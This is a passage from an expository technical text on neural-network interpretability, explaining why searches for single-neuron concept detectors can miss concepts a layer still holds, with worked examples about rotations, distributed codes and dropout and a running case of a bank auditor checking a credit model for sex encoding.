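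The threshold matters most when researchers disagree about what a detector has to do. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) examined a version of AlexNet trained on ImageNet, using 721,536 photographs that it had classified correctly. One neuron looks like a detector for monarch butterflies, because 59 of the 60 images that activated it most showed monarchs and its class selectivity was 0.92. But those 59 were only about 5 per cent of the 1,241 monarch images in the dataset, and 72 others did not activate the neuron at all. Gale and colleagues also measured the share of a class's images that activated a neuron more than any image from another class did. The highest share for any neuron they examined was 8 per cent.

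They concluded that the hidden layers of such networks contain no object detectors, which is fair for single neurons under a strict definition. But the network recognised every one of those monarch butterflies, so it can distinguish monarchs from other things. An auditor who used the strict definition and reported that the network lacks the concept would be wrong.

### Neurons that respond when a concept is missing

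All of these misses involve neurons that become more active when the concept is present, but a neuron can also carry a concept by becoming less active. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) says that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an input lowers the neuron's activation.

A neuron can respond to the absence of a concept if it has a negative weight from an earlier neuron that detects the concept and a positive input that keeps it active otherwise. If D is 1 for images with dogs and 0 for others, then ReLU(1 − D) is 0 when there is a dog and 1 when there isn't. The positive input can also come from another concept. If S is 1 for images with snow and 0 for others, then ReLU(S − D) is 1 only for images with snow and no dogs.

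Hesse and colleagues trained a small network to separate images with a green pixel from images without one, and it learned this arrangement. The output neuron for "no green pixel" developed a positive weight from a channel that responded to red and blue, and a negative weight from a channel that responded to green.

Two common ways of explaining a neuron tend to overlook that it can respond to the absence of a concept, such as a dog. Attribution divides the credit for an activation among the parts of a given image, so it cannot credit a dog that isn't there. Feature visualisation looks for the inputs that activate a neuron most, and for these neurons such inputs contain no dogs. Hesse and colleagues propose a simple change to each method. For attribution, they use images that contain the concept and look for negative values. For feature visualisation, they search for the inputs that activate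 the neuron least.

They then tested how common such neurons are in classifiers trained on ImageNet. For each channel in the last layer before the classifier, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a patch into a corner of each. In VGG-19, the mean activation fell from 2.98 to 2.68 with a random patch, and to 0.94 with one of the patches that activated the channel least. The least-activating patches reduced activation significantly more than random ones in all 512 channels of VGG-19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 neurons in a vision transformer. Because the researchers selected these patches for their low activations, the counts show that nearly every neuron has some pattern that suppresses it, but not that people would have a name for each pattern. Some patterns are easy to recognise, such as the Leonbergers in the patches that least activate a channel ResNet-50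 uses to identify border collies, another dog breed.

A neuron that encodes the absence of a concept can score badly in an ordinary search. The neuron ReLU(1 − D) separates dogs from other images perfectly, but it is always less active for dogs, so its AUC for "dog" is 0 and a search for the highest AUC ranks it last. The search should count an AUC near 0 as equally strong evidence as one near 1, or use mutual information, which is the same whether the concept raises or lowers the activation. Otherwise, the bank's auditor could miss a neuron that detects women perfectly because it responds only to men. The auditor should also record activations before the activation function where possible, because after ReLU, a neuron that the concept strongly suppresses can have the same zero output as one the concept doesn't affect.

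A neuron whose activation systematically falls when a dog is added to an image is evidence that the network has the concept, because a network that could not distinguish dogs from other things would not show this pattern. A one-sided search, which looks only for neurons that dogs activate, can give the same result, "no dog detector", for this neuron as for one that has no information about dogs.

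Hesse and colleagues also show how this can hide a bias. They trained a classifier of skin lesions on images in which every benign lesion appeared beside a colourful patch, then retrained it with a penalty for relying on the patch when predicting "benign". The share of attribution that fell on the patch dropped from 40 to 8 per cent, which suggested that the classifier had learned to ignore the patch. But when they put patches beside malignant lesions instead, the classifier recognised only 17 per cent of those lesions, because it still treated a missing patch as a sign of malignancy. Penalising its reliance on the patch when predicting "malignant" as well raised the figure to 43 per cent.

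### When ranking methods disagree

Researchers who study language models often rank a layer's neurons by how closely each is tied to a concept, then examine the top few. Nobody has a list of the correct neurons to compare such rankings with. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, therefore measured how far the methods agree with one another. If S₁ and S₂ are the sets of top neurons from two methods, their overlap is:

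overlap = |S₁ ∩ S₂| ÷ |S₁ ∪ S₂|

Two lists of ten neurons that share five have an overlap of 5 ÷ 15 = 0.33. A method's average overlap is the mean of its list's overlaps with every other method's list. A second measure, NeuronVote, combines the methods' rankings into one list, giving more weight to neurons ranked near the top, and measures each method's overlap with that list.

Fan and colleagues compared six methods on three language models, with grammatical categories such as parts of speech among the concepts. The Probeless method subtracts a neuron's mean activation for other words from its mean for words with the concept. Another method uses IoU. Three more train linear classifiers and rank neurons by their weights, with different penalties on large weights, and the last fits a Gaussian distribution to the activations. For parts of speech in BERT, the average overlaps were:

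| Method | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.27 |
| Linear classifier, both penalties (elastic net) | 0.26 |
| Linear classifier, penalty favouring few neurons (lasso) | 0.24 |
| Linear classifier, penalty spreading weight (ridge) | 0.18 |
| IoU | 0.16 |
| Gaussian | 0.09 |
| Random choice | 0.02 |

Some pairs of methods agreed much better, with Probeless and the elastic net reaching 66 per cent agreement in one layer. But Probeless and IoU never exceeded 30 per cent, even though both work directly from activations without training a classifier.

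Low agreement does not suggest that the concept is missing. Fan and colleagues note that different sets of neurons can learn the same concept. When several neurons carry similar information, the lasso tends to keep a few of them and the ridge penalty spreads weight over them all, so their lists can differ even if every neuron on both is relevant. If no neuron carried information about the concept, the lists would probably overlap about as little as random ones, unless the methods shared a bias. An overlap well above 0.02 is therefore weak evidence that the layer encodes the concept.

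Because the methods rank neurons differently, one method's ranking is not enough to support a null result. An auditor who examines only the ten neurons that IoU ranks highest and finds no detector may have skipped neurons that Probeless would rank first. A few thousand neurons are easy to score in full, and some evidence suggests that this is worth doing. Knauer and colleagues found that, in TabPFN, an exhaustive search recovered the most selective pairs of neuron and concept, which classifiers limited to a few neurons missed.

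Running several methods helps only if they differ in what they can detect. Probeless, IoU and the linear classifiers would all miss the neuron that gave middling activations for dogs, because dogs neither raise nor lower its activation on average. The Gaussian method could detect that its activations vary less for dogs than for other images, but that method agrees least with the rest. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that judging methods by consensus gives a low score to one that correctly finds neurons the others miss. If five methods all find nothing, they may share a limitation, so the auditor should include at least one that can detect any kind of dependence, such as mutual information.

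## Why every neuron can score low when the layer holds the concept

An auditor can score every neuron in a layer with several good methods and still find nothing, because no single neuron carries much of the concept. The joint code for dogs was an example with four neurons arranged by hand. Bau and colleagues produced the same effect in a trained image classifier by mixing the activations of one layer. Most of the layer's detectors disappeared, but the network could still compute exactly the same outputs.

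### Rotating a layer

A layer's activations for one input are the coordinates of a point in a space with one axis for each neuron. Rotating this space preserves the distances between points but gives every point new coordinates, each of which is a mixture of the old ones. For example, let neuron a be 1 if an image shows a dog, and neuron b be 1 if it shows snow. A rotation by 45 degrees replaces them with p = (a + b) ÷ √2 and q = (b − a) ÷ √2:

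| Image shows | a | b | p | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dog only | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| snow only | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| dog and snow | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

The value of a identifies every dog. If the four kinds of image are equally common, no cut-off on p or q alone classifies more than 75 per cent of the images correctly. But a equals (p − q) ÷ √2, so the two new coordinates together still identify every dog.

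The rest of the network can compensate for a rotation of the layer's activations. Let f(x) be the original activations, g the rest of the network, Q the matrix that rotates the activations, and Qᵀ its transpose, which undoes the rotation. If the rest of the network first applies Qᵀ to the rotated activations Qf(x), its output is g(QᵀQf(x)) = g(f(x)), the same as before for every input.

Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 neurons of conv5 in a version of AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, then ran Network Dissection on the result. The rotated layer had detectors for 80 per cent fewer distinct concepts. When they rotated the layer only partially, larger rotations reduced the number of concepts with detectors more. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on networks trained on scenes and on ImageNet, and the number fell in both.

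They also tested whether a network could learn to use a rotated layer without being given Qᵀ. They froze AlexNet's lower layers and retrained the upper ones from scratch, once on the original activations and once on rotated ones. The network classified 51.9 per cent of scenes correctly with the original activations and 51.7 per cent with the rotated ones, compared with 50.3 per cent before retraining.

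A rotation loses no information and doesn't make the information harder for a linear probe to read. If the auditor rotates a probe's weights along with the layer, the probe gives the same answer as before for every input. Of the five claims about what a network lacks, a rotation can therefore make "no single neuron is a detector" true while "no linear probe reads it" remains false. Even a careful search of the neurons that finds no detector can't establish that the layer lacks the concept.

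Engineers also use rotations to compress language models. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for storing each of a model's numbers in four bits, rotates the activations that pass between a transformer's blocks. The paper explains that the normalisation step at the start of a block divides these activations by their overall length, which a rotation leaves unchanged, so engineers can rotate the activations and adjust the weights on either side without changing the output. A later method, *ConQuR* (2026), also transforms activations inside the MLP, the part of each block that processes every word position separately. An auditor who recorded activations after that transformation would be scoring mixtures of the neurons that training produced, and should undo the transformation before searching.

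### Why the trained neurons are still worth searching

The rotation experiment also gives the best reason to search neurons, because rotating AlexNet reduced the number of detectors. If neurons were no more meaningful than random directions, the rotation should have replaced some detectors with others and left their number about the same. Earlier evidence had suggested that neurons were no more meaningful. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) compared the images that most activated single neurons with those that scored highest along random directions in the same layer. The images in each set seemed to share recognisable properties, such as a stroke in a particular part of a handwritten digit.

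The two findings differ partly because they rest on different evidence. A few strongly activating images can make almost any direction look like a detector. For the concept "head", Zhou and colleagues found that the top images along a rotated direction looked consistent, but the direction's IoU over the whole dataset was lower than the best single neuron's.

Training probably favours the neurons' axes because the activation function acts on each neuron separately. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tests this explanation with new activation functions that favour other directions. After training, activations clustered only around those directions, not around the neurons' axes.

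So an auditor is more likely to find a detector immediately after an activation function than elsewhere. Elhage and colleagues usually reserve the word "neuron" for such places. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of place matters in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. They compared the activations inside its MLPs with the MLPs' outputs, which are weighted sums of those activations. The task was to choose a verb that agreed with its subject, such as "are" after "The parents". In each place, they looked for a small set of coordinates that preserved the model's preference for the right verb when they fixed all the others at their average values.

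The sets they found among the activations were about 100 times smaller than those among the outputs. With an improved attribution method, about 200 neurons nearly reproduced the full model's preference, counting a neuron once for each word position where it mattered. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers introduced because they expected neurons to be hard to interpret, needed about as many learned features. Similarly, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) finds that many features learned by transcoders, networks trained to imitate an MLP using sparse features, are single neurons "in disguise".

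A null result from MLP activations is stronger evidence that a concept is absent than one from MLP outputs, where no mechanism aligns concepts with single coordinates. But even among the activations, Arora and colleagues needed a group of neurons to reproduce a simple grammatical choice.

The trained axes also aren't the best available. Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023), in *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*, searched without labels for a rotation in which each image location strongly activates only a few directions. They applied this method to the last convolutional layers of AlexNet, GoogLeNet, ResNet18 and VGG16, then labelled the directions with Network Dissection. In all four networks, the learned directions matched concepts better overall than the neurons. They also matched a wider range of concepts in every network except VGG16,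 where the range was about the same.

Part of this gain may come from the cut-offs rather than the rotation. Doumanoglou and colleagues used learned cut-offs for their directions but kept the top 0.5 per cent rule for neurons, which limits the IoU of concepts that cover a large or very small area. Still, a layer's neurons can represent its concepts much better than random directions do, while other directions represent them better still.

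### A concept spread over 1,024 neurons

Each neuron's signal can be weak even when the whole layer separates two classes almost perfectly. For example, suppose one layer of the bank's network has 1,024 neurons. Among both women and men, each neuron's activation follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and this noise is independent from neuron to neuron. The averages for women and men are 4 standard deviations apart along one direction, to which every neuron contributes equally.

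If a direction of length 1 gives 1,024 neurons equal weight, each weight is 1 ÷ √1,024 = 1/32, so the two averages differ by only 4 ÷ 32 = 0.125 on each neuron. Adding all the activations recovers the full separation. The 1,024 differences add up to 128. Because independent noise partly cancels, the standard deviation of the sum grows only to √1,024 = 32, which puts the two averages 128 ÷ 32 = 4 standard deviations apart.

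To turn a separation d into an AUC, compare a randomly chosen woman with a randomly chosen man. The difference between their activations has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √2, so the probability that the woman's is higher is:

AUC = Φ(d ÷ √2)

The AUC is Φ(2.83) = 0.998 for the direction and Φ(0.088) = 0.535 for a single neuron, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If half the applicants are women, the best cut-off on the direction classifies 97.7 per cent of applicants correctly, and the best cut-off on a single neuron 52.5 per cent. The auditor at the start, who found that no neuron did much better than chance, could have been looking at a layer like this one.

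Spreading the concept over far fewer neurons is enough to hide it from a strict search:

| Neurons that share the concept equally | Separation on each | AUC of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.998 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.921 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.760 |
| 64 | 0.5 | 0.638 |
| 256 | 0.25 | 0.570 |
| 1,024 | 0.125 | 0.535 |

A neuron needs a separation of at least 1.81 to reach an AUC of 0.9, the threshold for counting as a detector. Four neurons that share the concept equally would all pass, but with five, each would have an AUC of 0.897 and the search would find none of them.

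Every neuron can still score low when the concept is spread unevenly. A random rotation of the layer gives the neurons unequal shares of the concept, with a typical size of 0.125. The largest of 1,024 such shares is usually about 3.4 times that, or 0.43, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.62 (or 0.38 if the neuron is less active for women). This is true even if one neuron carried the entire concept before the rotation, because a random rotation is equally likely to turn the concept's direction to any other. The rotation would then lower the best single neuron's AUC from 0.998 to about 0.62, while the best linear probe would remain as accurate as before.

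### Strong detectors and significant neurons

If the auditor searches this layer for neurons with an AUC of at least 0.9, they will find none, even with unlimited data. But every neuron is weakly related to the concept, and a significance test can detect that relation with enough examples.

Testing 1,024 neurons gives many opportunities for a false alarm. The simplest correction divides the usual 5 per cent level by 1,024, so each neuron must pass a test at about 0.005 per cent. For a two-sided comparison of averages, the number of examples needed from each class is:

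n = 2(z₁ + z₂)² ÷ d²

The corrected level requires a result z₁ = 4.06 standard errors from zero, and z₂ = 0.84 gives the test an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. With d = 0.125, n is about 3,100 women and 3,100 men. A smaller sample can still reveal some of the neurons:

| Examples per class | Neurons expected to pass |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.8 |
| 200 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 105 |
| 3,100 | 820 |

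With 100 examples per class, there is about an even chance that no neuron passes. With 3,100, about 820 neurons would be significant, but a search for a strong detector would still find nothing. An auditor should therefore record both how strong the best neuron is and how many neurons are significantly related to the concept. Hundreds of weak but significant neurons are a warning that a group of them might separate the classes well, although they could also be responding to something else, such as part-time work.

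Reading the neurons together needs much less data. An auditor with 100 examples per class could weight each neuron by the difference between its average activations for women and men. Errors in these estimates would reduce the separation from 4 to about 2.6, but the AUC on new applicants would still be about 0.97.

These figures hold only if the noise is independent across neurons. If the noise in every pair of neurons had a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation of the sum would be 107 instead of 32, the separation would fall to 1.2, and the AUC of the best direction would fall to 0.80. Each neuron's AUC would still be 0.535. The same single-neuron scores can therefore occur with an almost perfect joint code or a mediocre one, and the auditor has to test combinations of neurons to find out which the layer has. Some joint codes, such as A and B in the bank's first layer, can't be read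 by any weighted sum.

### How many filters a concept needs

Trained networks don't spread every concept evenly over a layer. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) measured how much better several filters (the neurons of a convolutional network) together represent a concept than the best single filter does. They mainly studied AlexNet trained on ImageNet, using 1,189 concepts from Broden, the labelled dataset used in Network Dissection.

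One of their tasks was segmentation, or marking the pixels that show a concept, for the 682 concepts with pixel labels. For the single-filter score, they chose the filter with the best IoU on training images and measured its IoU on separate validation images. For the combined score, they converted each filter's activation map to ones and zeros, using the usual top 0.5 per cent cut-off. They then learned a weight for every filter, added the weighted maps and marked the pixels where the total was positive.

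The other task, classification, was to decide whether an image contained the concept anywhere. They averaged each filter's activations over the whole image and trained a linear classifier on the averages. To test smaller groups, they chose a number of filters to keep, took those with the largest weights, and trained a new classifier on only those.

The combinations did better on average in both tasks, with gains of up to four times for some colours. For most concepts, the combination was at least as good as the best single filter:

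| Layer | Share of concepts in segmentation | Share of concepts in classification |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| conv2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| conv3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| conv4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| conv5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

In principle, a combination of filters should never do worse than the best single filter, since it could give every other filter a weight of zero. Fong and Vedaldi attribute the exceptions to training. Of the 133 concepts for which the combined classifier did worse at conv5, 103 had at most 20 positive training examples, and the classifiers had overfitted to them. In segmentation, the exceptions also included objects that covered less than 1 per cent of an image on average. A combined search can therefore also miss a concept that the layer holds if the auditor has too few examples.

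The number of filters needed at conv5 varied with the kind of concept. In segmentation, average performance peaked at 8 filters for materials and parts of objects, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. In classification, performance on scenes was close to its best with about 15 filters, and most other categories levelled off by 50. These numbers are far above one, but most are well below the layer's full width, so AlexNet's concepts mostly fall between the single detector and the even spread in the calculation.

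Some of the fourfold gain for colours, and some of the need for 128 filters, may come from the top 0.5 per cent cut-off. The cut-off limits a single filter's IoU for concepts that cover a large area, as many colours do, while a combination can mark every position that any of its filters marks. The classification results don't have this problem, because they use average activations with no cut-off, and combinations still did at least as well as single filters for 88.1 per cent of concepts at conv5.

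Fong and Vedaldi also found that the best filter for a dog or a train often missed the concept in individual images, because no activation reached the cut-off. The standard IoU doesn't show this because it pools the pixels of all the images. The best filter for one concept was also often the best for others. At conv1, about 15 per cent of filters were the best choice for at least 20 concepts in segmentation, and a similar share for at least 30 in classification. Some concepts share a filter because they look alike. Filter 66 at conv5, for example, responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows.

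Concepts seem to be more distributed in networks that learn without human labels. Fong and Vedaldi examined five of these networks, trained on tasks such as tracking objects in video or matching images with sounds. Combining filters improved segmentation by five to six times in these networks, compared with two to four times in networks trained on labelled images. Failing to find a single neuron that detects a concept is therefore even weaker evidence that the concept is absent when the network was trained without labels.

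Even when every neuron scores low, an auditor can use the ranking of their scores to choose which neurons to combine first. For 82 per cent of the concepts with pixel labels, the filters' individual IoU scores at conv5 were significantly correlated with their positive weights in the combination, so the filters that came closest to detecting a concept alone tended to contribute most.

### How people judge neurons and directions

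Some auditors work without labels, looking at the images that activate a neuron most and judging whether they share a concept. *Local vs distributed representations* (2024) tests whether people find such images more coherent for single neurons or for directions that involve a whole layer. The researchers recruited 560 people for three experiments and analysed 15,720 answers from the 393 who passed practice trials and attention checks.

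They began with 80 neurons from 43 layers of ResNet50. For each neuron, they collected the 300 images that activated it most. They then used a method called CRAFT to describe the layer's activations for these images as sums of a few directions, and chose the direction that was most often the strongest. If a neuron responded to both dogs and snow, for example, this direction might correspond to dogs alone.

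Each participant saw images for either neurons or directions. In every trial, nine images that strongly activated the neuron or direction appeared on one side of the screen, and nine that activated it weakly appeared on the other. The participant had to decide which of two further images belonged with the strongly activating ones.

Participants chose correctly more often for directions than for neurons in all three experiments, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. If all the strongly activating images show monkeys and none of the others do, a participant can answer correctly without knowing which visual pattern the neuron responds to. For the second experiment, the researchers therefore tried to choose weakly activating images from the same or related classes. In the third, they added synthetic images designed to show what a neuron or direction responds to.

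The network also relied more on the directions than on the original neurons. Zeroing the activation along a direction usually lowered the network's score for the image's class more than zeroing the original neuron did, and the difference was again larger in deeper layers. This is partly expected, since removing a direction can change many neurons at once.

The experiments measure whether images look alike to people, which the researchers call only a loose proxy for interpretability. They also don't use a list of concepts, so they can't show how often a search for a particular concept would fail. But they do show that judging neurons by eye is risky, especially in deep layers, where most object detectors appear. An auditor may dismiss a neuron because its top images look like an incoherent mixture, even though the neuron contributes to a direction that responds to one recognisable thing.

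## How dropout can copy or spread a concept

Bau and colleagues spread concepts over a layer by rotating it after training. Dropout may do something similar during training. Some theorists argue that it fills a layer with copies of a detector, and others that it mixes concepts together. An auditor needs to know which to expect, because copies and mixtures make different tests fail.

*Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) describes the standard procedure, which drops each neuron independently with probability p for every training example. Some papers use p for the probability of keeping a neuron, but here it is always the probability of dropping one. The most convenient version also divides the surviving activations by 1 − p, which keeps each neuron's average activation the same. Srivastava and colleagues often got the best results by dropping half the neurons in the hidden layers,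 which lie between input and output.

### Why copies reduce the noise

Suppose an output should be 1 whenever an image shows a dog. In the layer below, k copies of a neuron each have an activation of 1 for dogs and 0 for everything else. The output is a weighted sum of their activations, with weights w₁ to wₖ that add up to 1. Without dropout, the output for a dog is 1, however unequal the weights are.

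With dropout, let mᵢ be 1 if neuron i survives and 0 if it doesn't. The output for a dog becomes:

y = Σ wᵢmᵢ ÷ (1 − p)

Each mᵢ ÷ (1 − p) has an average of 1, so the output is still right on average. The variance of each is the average of its square minus 1, or 1 ÷ (1 − p) − 1 = p ÷ (1 − p). Because neurons drop out independently, their variances add up, each multiplied by the square of its weight:

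Var(y) = p ÷ (1 − p) × Σ wᵢ²

If training minimises the squared error, this variance is the entire remaining error for dogs. If we write each weight wᵢ as 1/k + eᵢ, the deviations eᵢ sum to zero because the weights sum to 1, so Σ wᵢ² = 1/k + Σ eᵢ². The variance is therefore smallest when every deviation is zero and every weight is 1/k.

| Copies | Variance at p = 0.2 | Variance at p = 0.5 | Signal lost if one copy is later removed |
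|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 20% |
| 10 | 0.025 | 0.1 | 10% |

Training could also lower the variance by shrinking the weights, but this would make the output too low on average. Copies would still reduce the error. At p = 0.5, the best total weight for a single neuron is 0.5, which leaves an average squared error of 0.5. With ten copies, the best total weight is 0.91 and the error is 0.09.

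The benefit of each further copy falls quickly. At p = 0.5, the second copy reduces the variance by 0.5 and the tenth by only 0.011, so at some point a neuron is more useful for representing another concept. At p = 0.1, even the second copy reduces it by only 0.056.

Copies help one of the auditor's two main tests, searching by activation scores, but hinder the other, zeroing single neurons. Suppose the bank's network lowers women's credit scores by 20 points, using ten equally weighted neurons that each detect women. A search by activation scores finds all ten. But zeroing any one of them raises women's credit scores by only 2 points, so an auditor who ignores changes below 5 points would conclude that none of them matters.

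The same variance appears in networks with activation functions. Zhang and Xu (2022) prove in *Implicit regularization of dropout* that dropout before a linear output adds a penalty proportional to the sum of each neuron's squared contributions to that output. Suppose one neuron detects dogs in photographs and another detects them in drawings. On any dog image, one contributes 1 and the other 0, so the squares sum to 1. If both instead respond to every dog, contributing 0.5 each, the squares sum to 0.5. Dropout therefore favors two general dog detectors over two specialized ones.

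Zhang and Xu also show that training can reduce the penalty by aligning neurons in simple ReLU networks with one-dimensional inputs. If two neurons face the same way but switch on at different points within the same inner gap between training examples, a tiny change to the weights lowers the penalty without worsening the fit. They call this alignment condensation, and note that not every network trained with dropout shows it clearly.

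*An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (2025) describes how to split a neuron into two with the same input weights, dividing its output weight between them. This leaves the network's outputs unchanged but makes the network more tolerant of dropout.

### When equal shares produce mixtures

The derivation assumed that every neuron carried the concept "dog" and nothing else. When a network has several concepts to carry, training can also reduce the noise from dropout by mixing them. *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout* (Mianjy, Arora and Vidal, 2018) analyses networks with one hidden layer and no activation function. In these networks, dropout adds p ÷ (1 − p) times a sum over neurons to the training loss. Each neuron contributes the squared size of its input weights times the squared size of its output weights. The paper proves that in every optimal network, the size of a neuron's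 input weights times the size of its output weights is the same for all neurons.

Suppose such a network receives two independent inputs, "dog" and "snow", each equally likely to be 1 (present) or −1 (absent). It outputs three times the dog input and leaves the snow input unchanged. We assume each neuron uses the same weights for reading and writing, and compare several ways of computing this function at p = 0.5. Detectors again need an AUC of at least 0.9.

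| Hidden neurons | Arrangement | Variance added by dropout | Dog detectors | Snow detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | One for each concept | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Both mix dog and snow | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | Three for dog, one for snow | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | All mix dog and snow | 4 | 4 | 0 |

With two neurons, the separate code gives one neuron a weight of √3 for dog and the other a weight of 1 for snow. Rotating the code by 45 degrees gives both neurons a weight of 1.22 for dog, and weights of 0.71 and −0.71 for snow. The rotation keeps the outputs the same and lowers the variance from 10 to 8, but it removes the snow detector. Each neuron now separates snow from no snow with an AUC of only 0.75, one with higher values for snow and the other with lower values. A linear probe can still detect snow perfectly from the difference between the neurons.

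With four neurons, copying and mixing reduce the variance equally well. Both give the equal shares that the theorem requires, so we can't use the theorem to predict whether a search of individual neurons will find the concept of snow.

Dropout noise can also make the optimal network leave out a concept. If the target outputs are three times dog and one times snow, and p = 0.5, the formula in Mianjy and colleagues gives an optimal two-neuron network that computes twice dog and ignores snow. With four neurons, the optimal network computes 2.33 times dog and 0.33 times snow. If a search found no neuron for snow, concluding that the network lacks the concept would be correct for the two-neuron network but possibly wrong for the four-neuron one.

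*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) found fewer effective features in small networks trained with more dropout, and proposes a similar explanation. If each feature has to occupy several neurons, fewer features fit, and the network discards the less essential ones. For example, a layer of 1,000 neurons with ten copies of every detector has room for only 100 concepts.

Rotations like the one in the table can be made without changing what the network computes only because these networks have no activation function. After a ReLU, mixing two neurons usually changes what later layers can compute, so the case for mixtures is weaker in networks with ReLUs.

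### Neurons that cannot rely on partners

Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, introduced dropout to prevent co-adaptation, in which a neuron is useful only alongside several specific others. Ordinary training adjusts each neuron according to what all the others are doing, so a neuron can end up correcting its neighbours' mistakes. This works poorly if any neighbour may be missing. The inventors didn't expect dropout to produce copies.

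For example, suppose neuron 1 responds to dogs and wolves, and neuron 2 responds only to wolves. An output that subtracts neuron 2 from neuron 1 identifies dogs perfectly. But whenever dropout removes only neuron 2, the output wrongly identifies wolves as dogs. On a wolf image, the two contributions are 1 and −1, so at p = 0.5 dropout adds a variance of 2, although the output is correct on average. A neuron that responded only to dogs would contribute nothing on wolf images, so it would add no variance. The variance argument therefore suggests that dropout favors neurons that detect a concept on their own, as well as copies of those neurons.

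Srivastava and colleagues compare large co-adapted groups to conspiracies. They argue that ten conspiracies of five people are probably a better way to create havoc than one conspiracy of fifty in which everyone has to play their part. If each person has a 0.5 probability of not turning up, the chance that at least one group of five is complete is 1 − (31/32)¹⁰, or 27 per cent. The chance that all fifty turn up is about one in 10¹⁵.

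They also considered whether a network would protect itself by making many copies of each neuron. They rejected this as a poor solution, for the same reason that engineers don't protect a message from noise just by repeating it, and expected neurons in the same layer to keep learning different things. *Analytic theory of dropout regularization* (Mori and Mignacco, 2025), another theoretical analysis, also suggests that dropout discourages exact copies. It finds that dropout reduces harmful correlations between hidden neurons in two-layer networks, and exact copies would be perfectly correlated.

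Both predictions are that dropout should make individual neurons more useful, but they differ on whether several neurons will do the same job. A layer with neurons to spare can copy a concept and lose little, but when there are more useful concepts than neurons, each copy takes the place of something else.

### The odds of surviving dropout

A joint code that needs all n of its neurons survives intact with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If k neurons are copies, at least one survives with probability 1 − pᵏ. For five neurons the difference is large:

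| Dropout rate | All five neurons of a joint code survive | At least one of five copies survives |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 99.999% |
| 20% | 33% | 99.97% |
| 50% | 3.1% | 96.9% |

*Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* (2022) makes the same distinction in terms of information. Dropout disrupts unique information, which only one neuron carries, and synergistic information, which requires several neurons together, while redundant information persists in any copies that remain. A local code for a concept is unique information. The information about sex in the bank's neurons A and B is synergistic, since neither neuron reveals anything about sex alone.

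*When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* argues on similar grounds for local codes with duplicates. At a dropout rate of 20 per cent, a code distributed over the whole layer loses about a fifth of its information every time. Dropout removes a single detector completely 20 per cent of the time and otherwise leaves it untouched. If there are two copies, it removes both only 4 per cent of the time.

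This argument depends on how much damage a partial loss does. The distributed code and the single detector both lose 20 per cent on average, but the distributed code has constant small losses, while the single detector occasionally loses everything. The small losses are worse if the network needs an exact pattern, but easier to tolerate if it only adds up many small signals.

The concept spread evenly over 1,024 of the bank's neurons is tolerant of dropout. If dropout removes half of them, the separation between women and men in the sum of the other 512 falls from 4 standard deviations to 2.8, and the AUC falls from 0.998 to 0.977. If one neuron carried the whole concept, 50 per cent dropout would erase it half the time.

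A joint code can therefore survive dropout if it has enough redundancy. Dropout discourages arrangements like that of neurons A and B, where losing either one destroys the concept, but it does not rule out a code that spreads a concept across so many neurons that no single one is a detector.

### Dropout as a noisy channel

Coding theory gives a more general reason to expect mixtures. Engineers add redundancy to messages sent through an unreliable channel so that the receiver can repair errors. *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (Marshall and Kirchner, 2024) treats a layer with dropout as such a channel, in which each neuron's activation either arrives or is erased.

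A layer without dropout can carry some amount of information, C. A code with no redundancy loses a share p of its information at each dropout layer, so after N dropout layers it carries about C(1 − p)ᴺ. A code that repairs the losses at every layer can carry C(1 − p) through all of them. With p = 0.2 and five dropout layers, the first code retains 33 per cent of C and the second 80 per cent.

Copying a concept adds redundancy but uses neurons inefficiently. Let A and B be two independent concepts, each 1 if present and −1 if absent. A layer with three neurons for them can store A twice and B once, or store A, B and their product AB. In the second case, any two neurons determine the third. For example, if dropout erases A, multiplying B by AB recovers it.

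| Code | Neurons | Chance that both concepts survive at p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 2 | 64% |
| A, A, B | 3 | 77% |
| A, B, AB | 3 | 90% |
| A, A, B, B | 4 | 92% |

The product neuron responds to a combination of the two concepts, and its AUC for either one alone is 0.5. Marshall and Kirchner argue that noise discourages codes in which each neuron has a single meaning, because dropout destroys information in them. They say dropout also destroys information in superposition codes packed too tightly to leave any redundancy, but that a polysemantic code with room for error correction can recover.

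The capacity result shows how much information some code could carry, but training may not find that code. An error-correcting code can also leave some concepts detectable in individual neurons. In the example, A and B each keep a detector, and only the extra neuron mixes them. Coding theorists call such a code systematic because it includes the original message unchanged.

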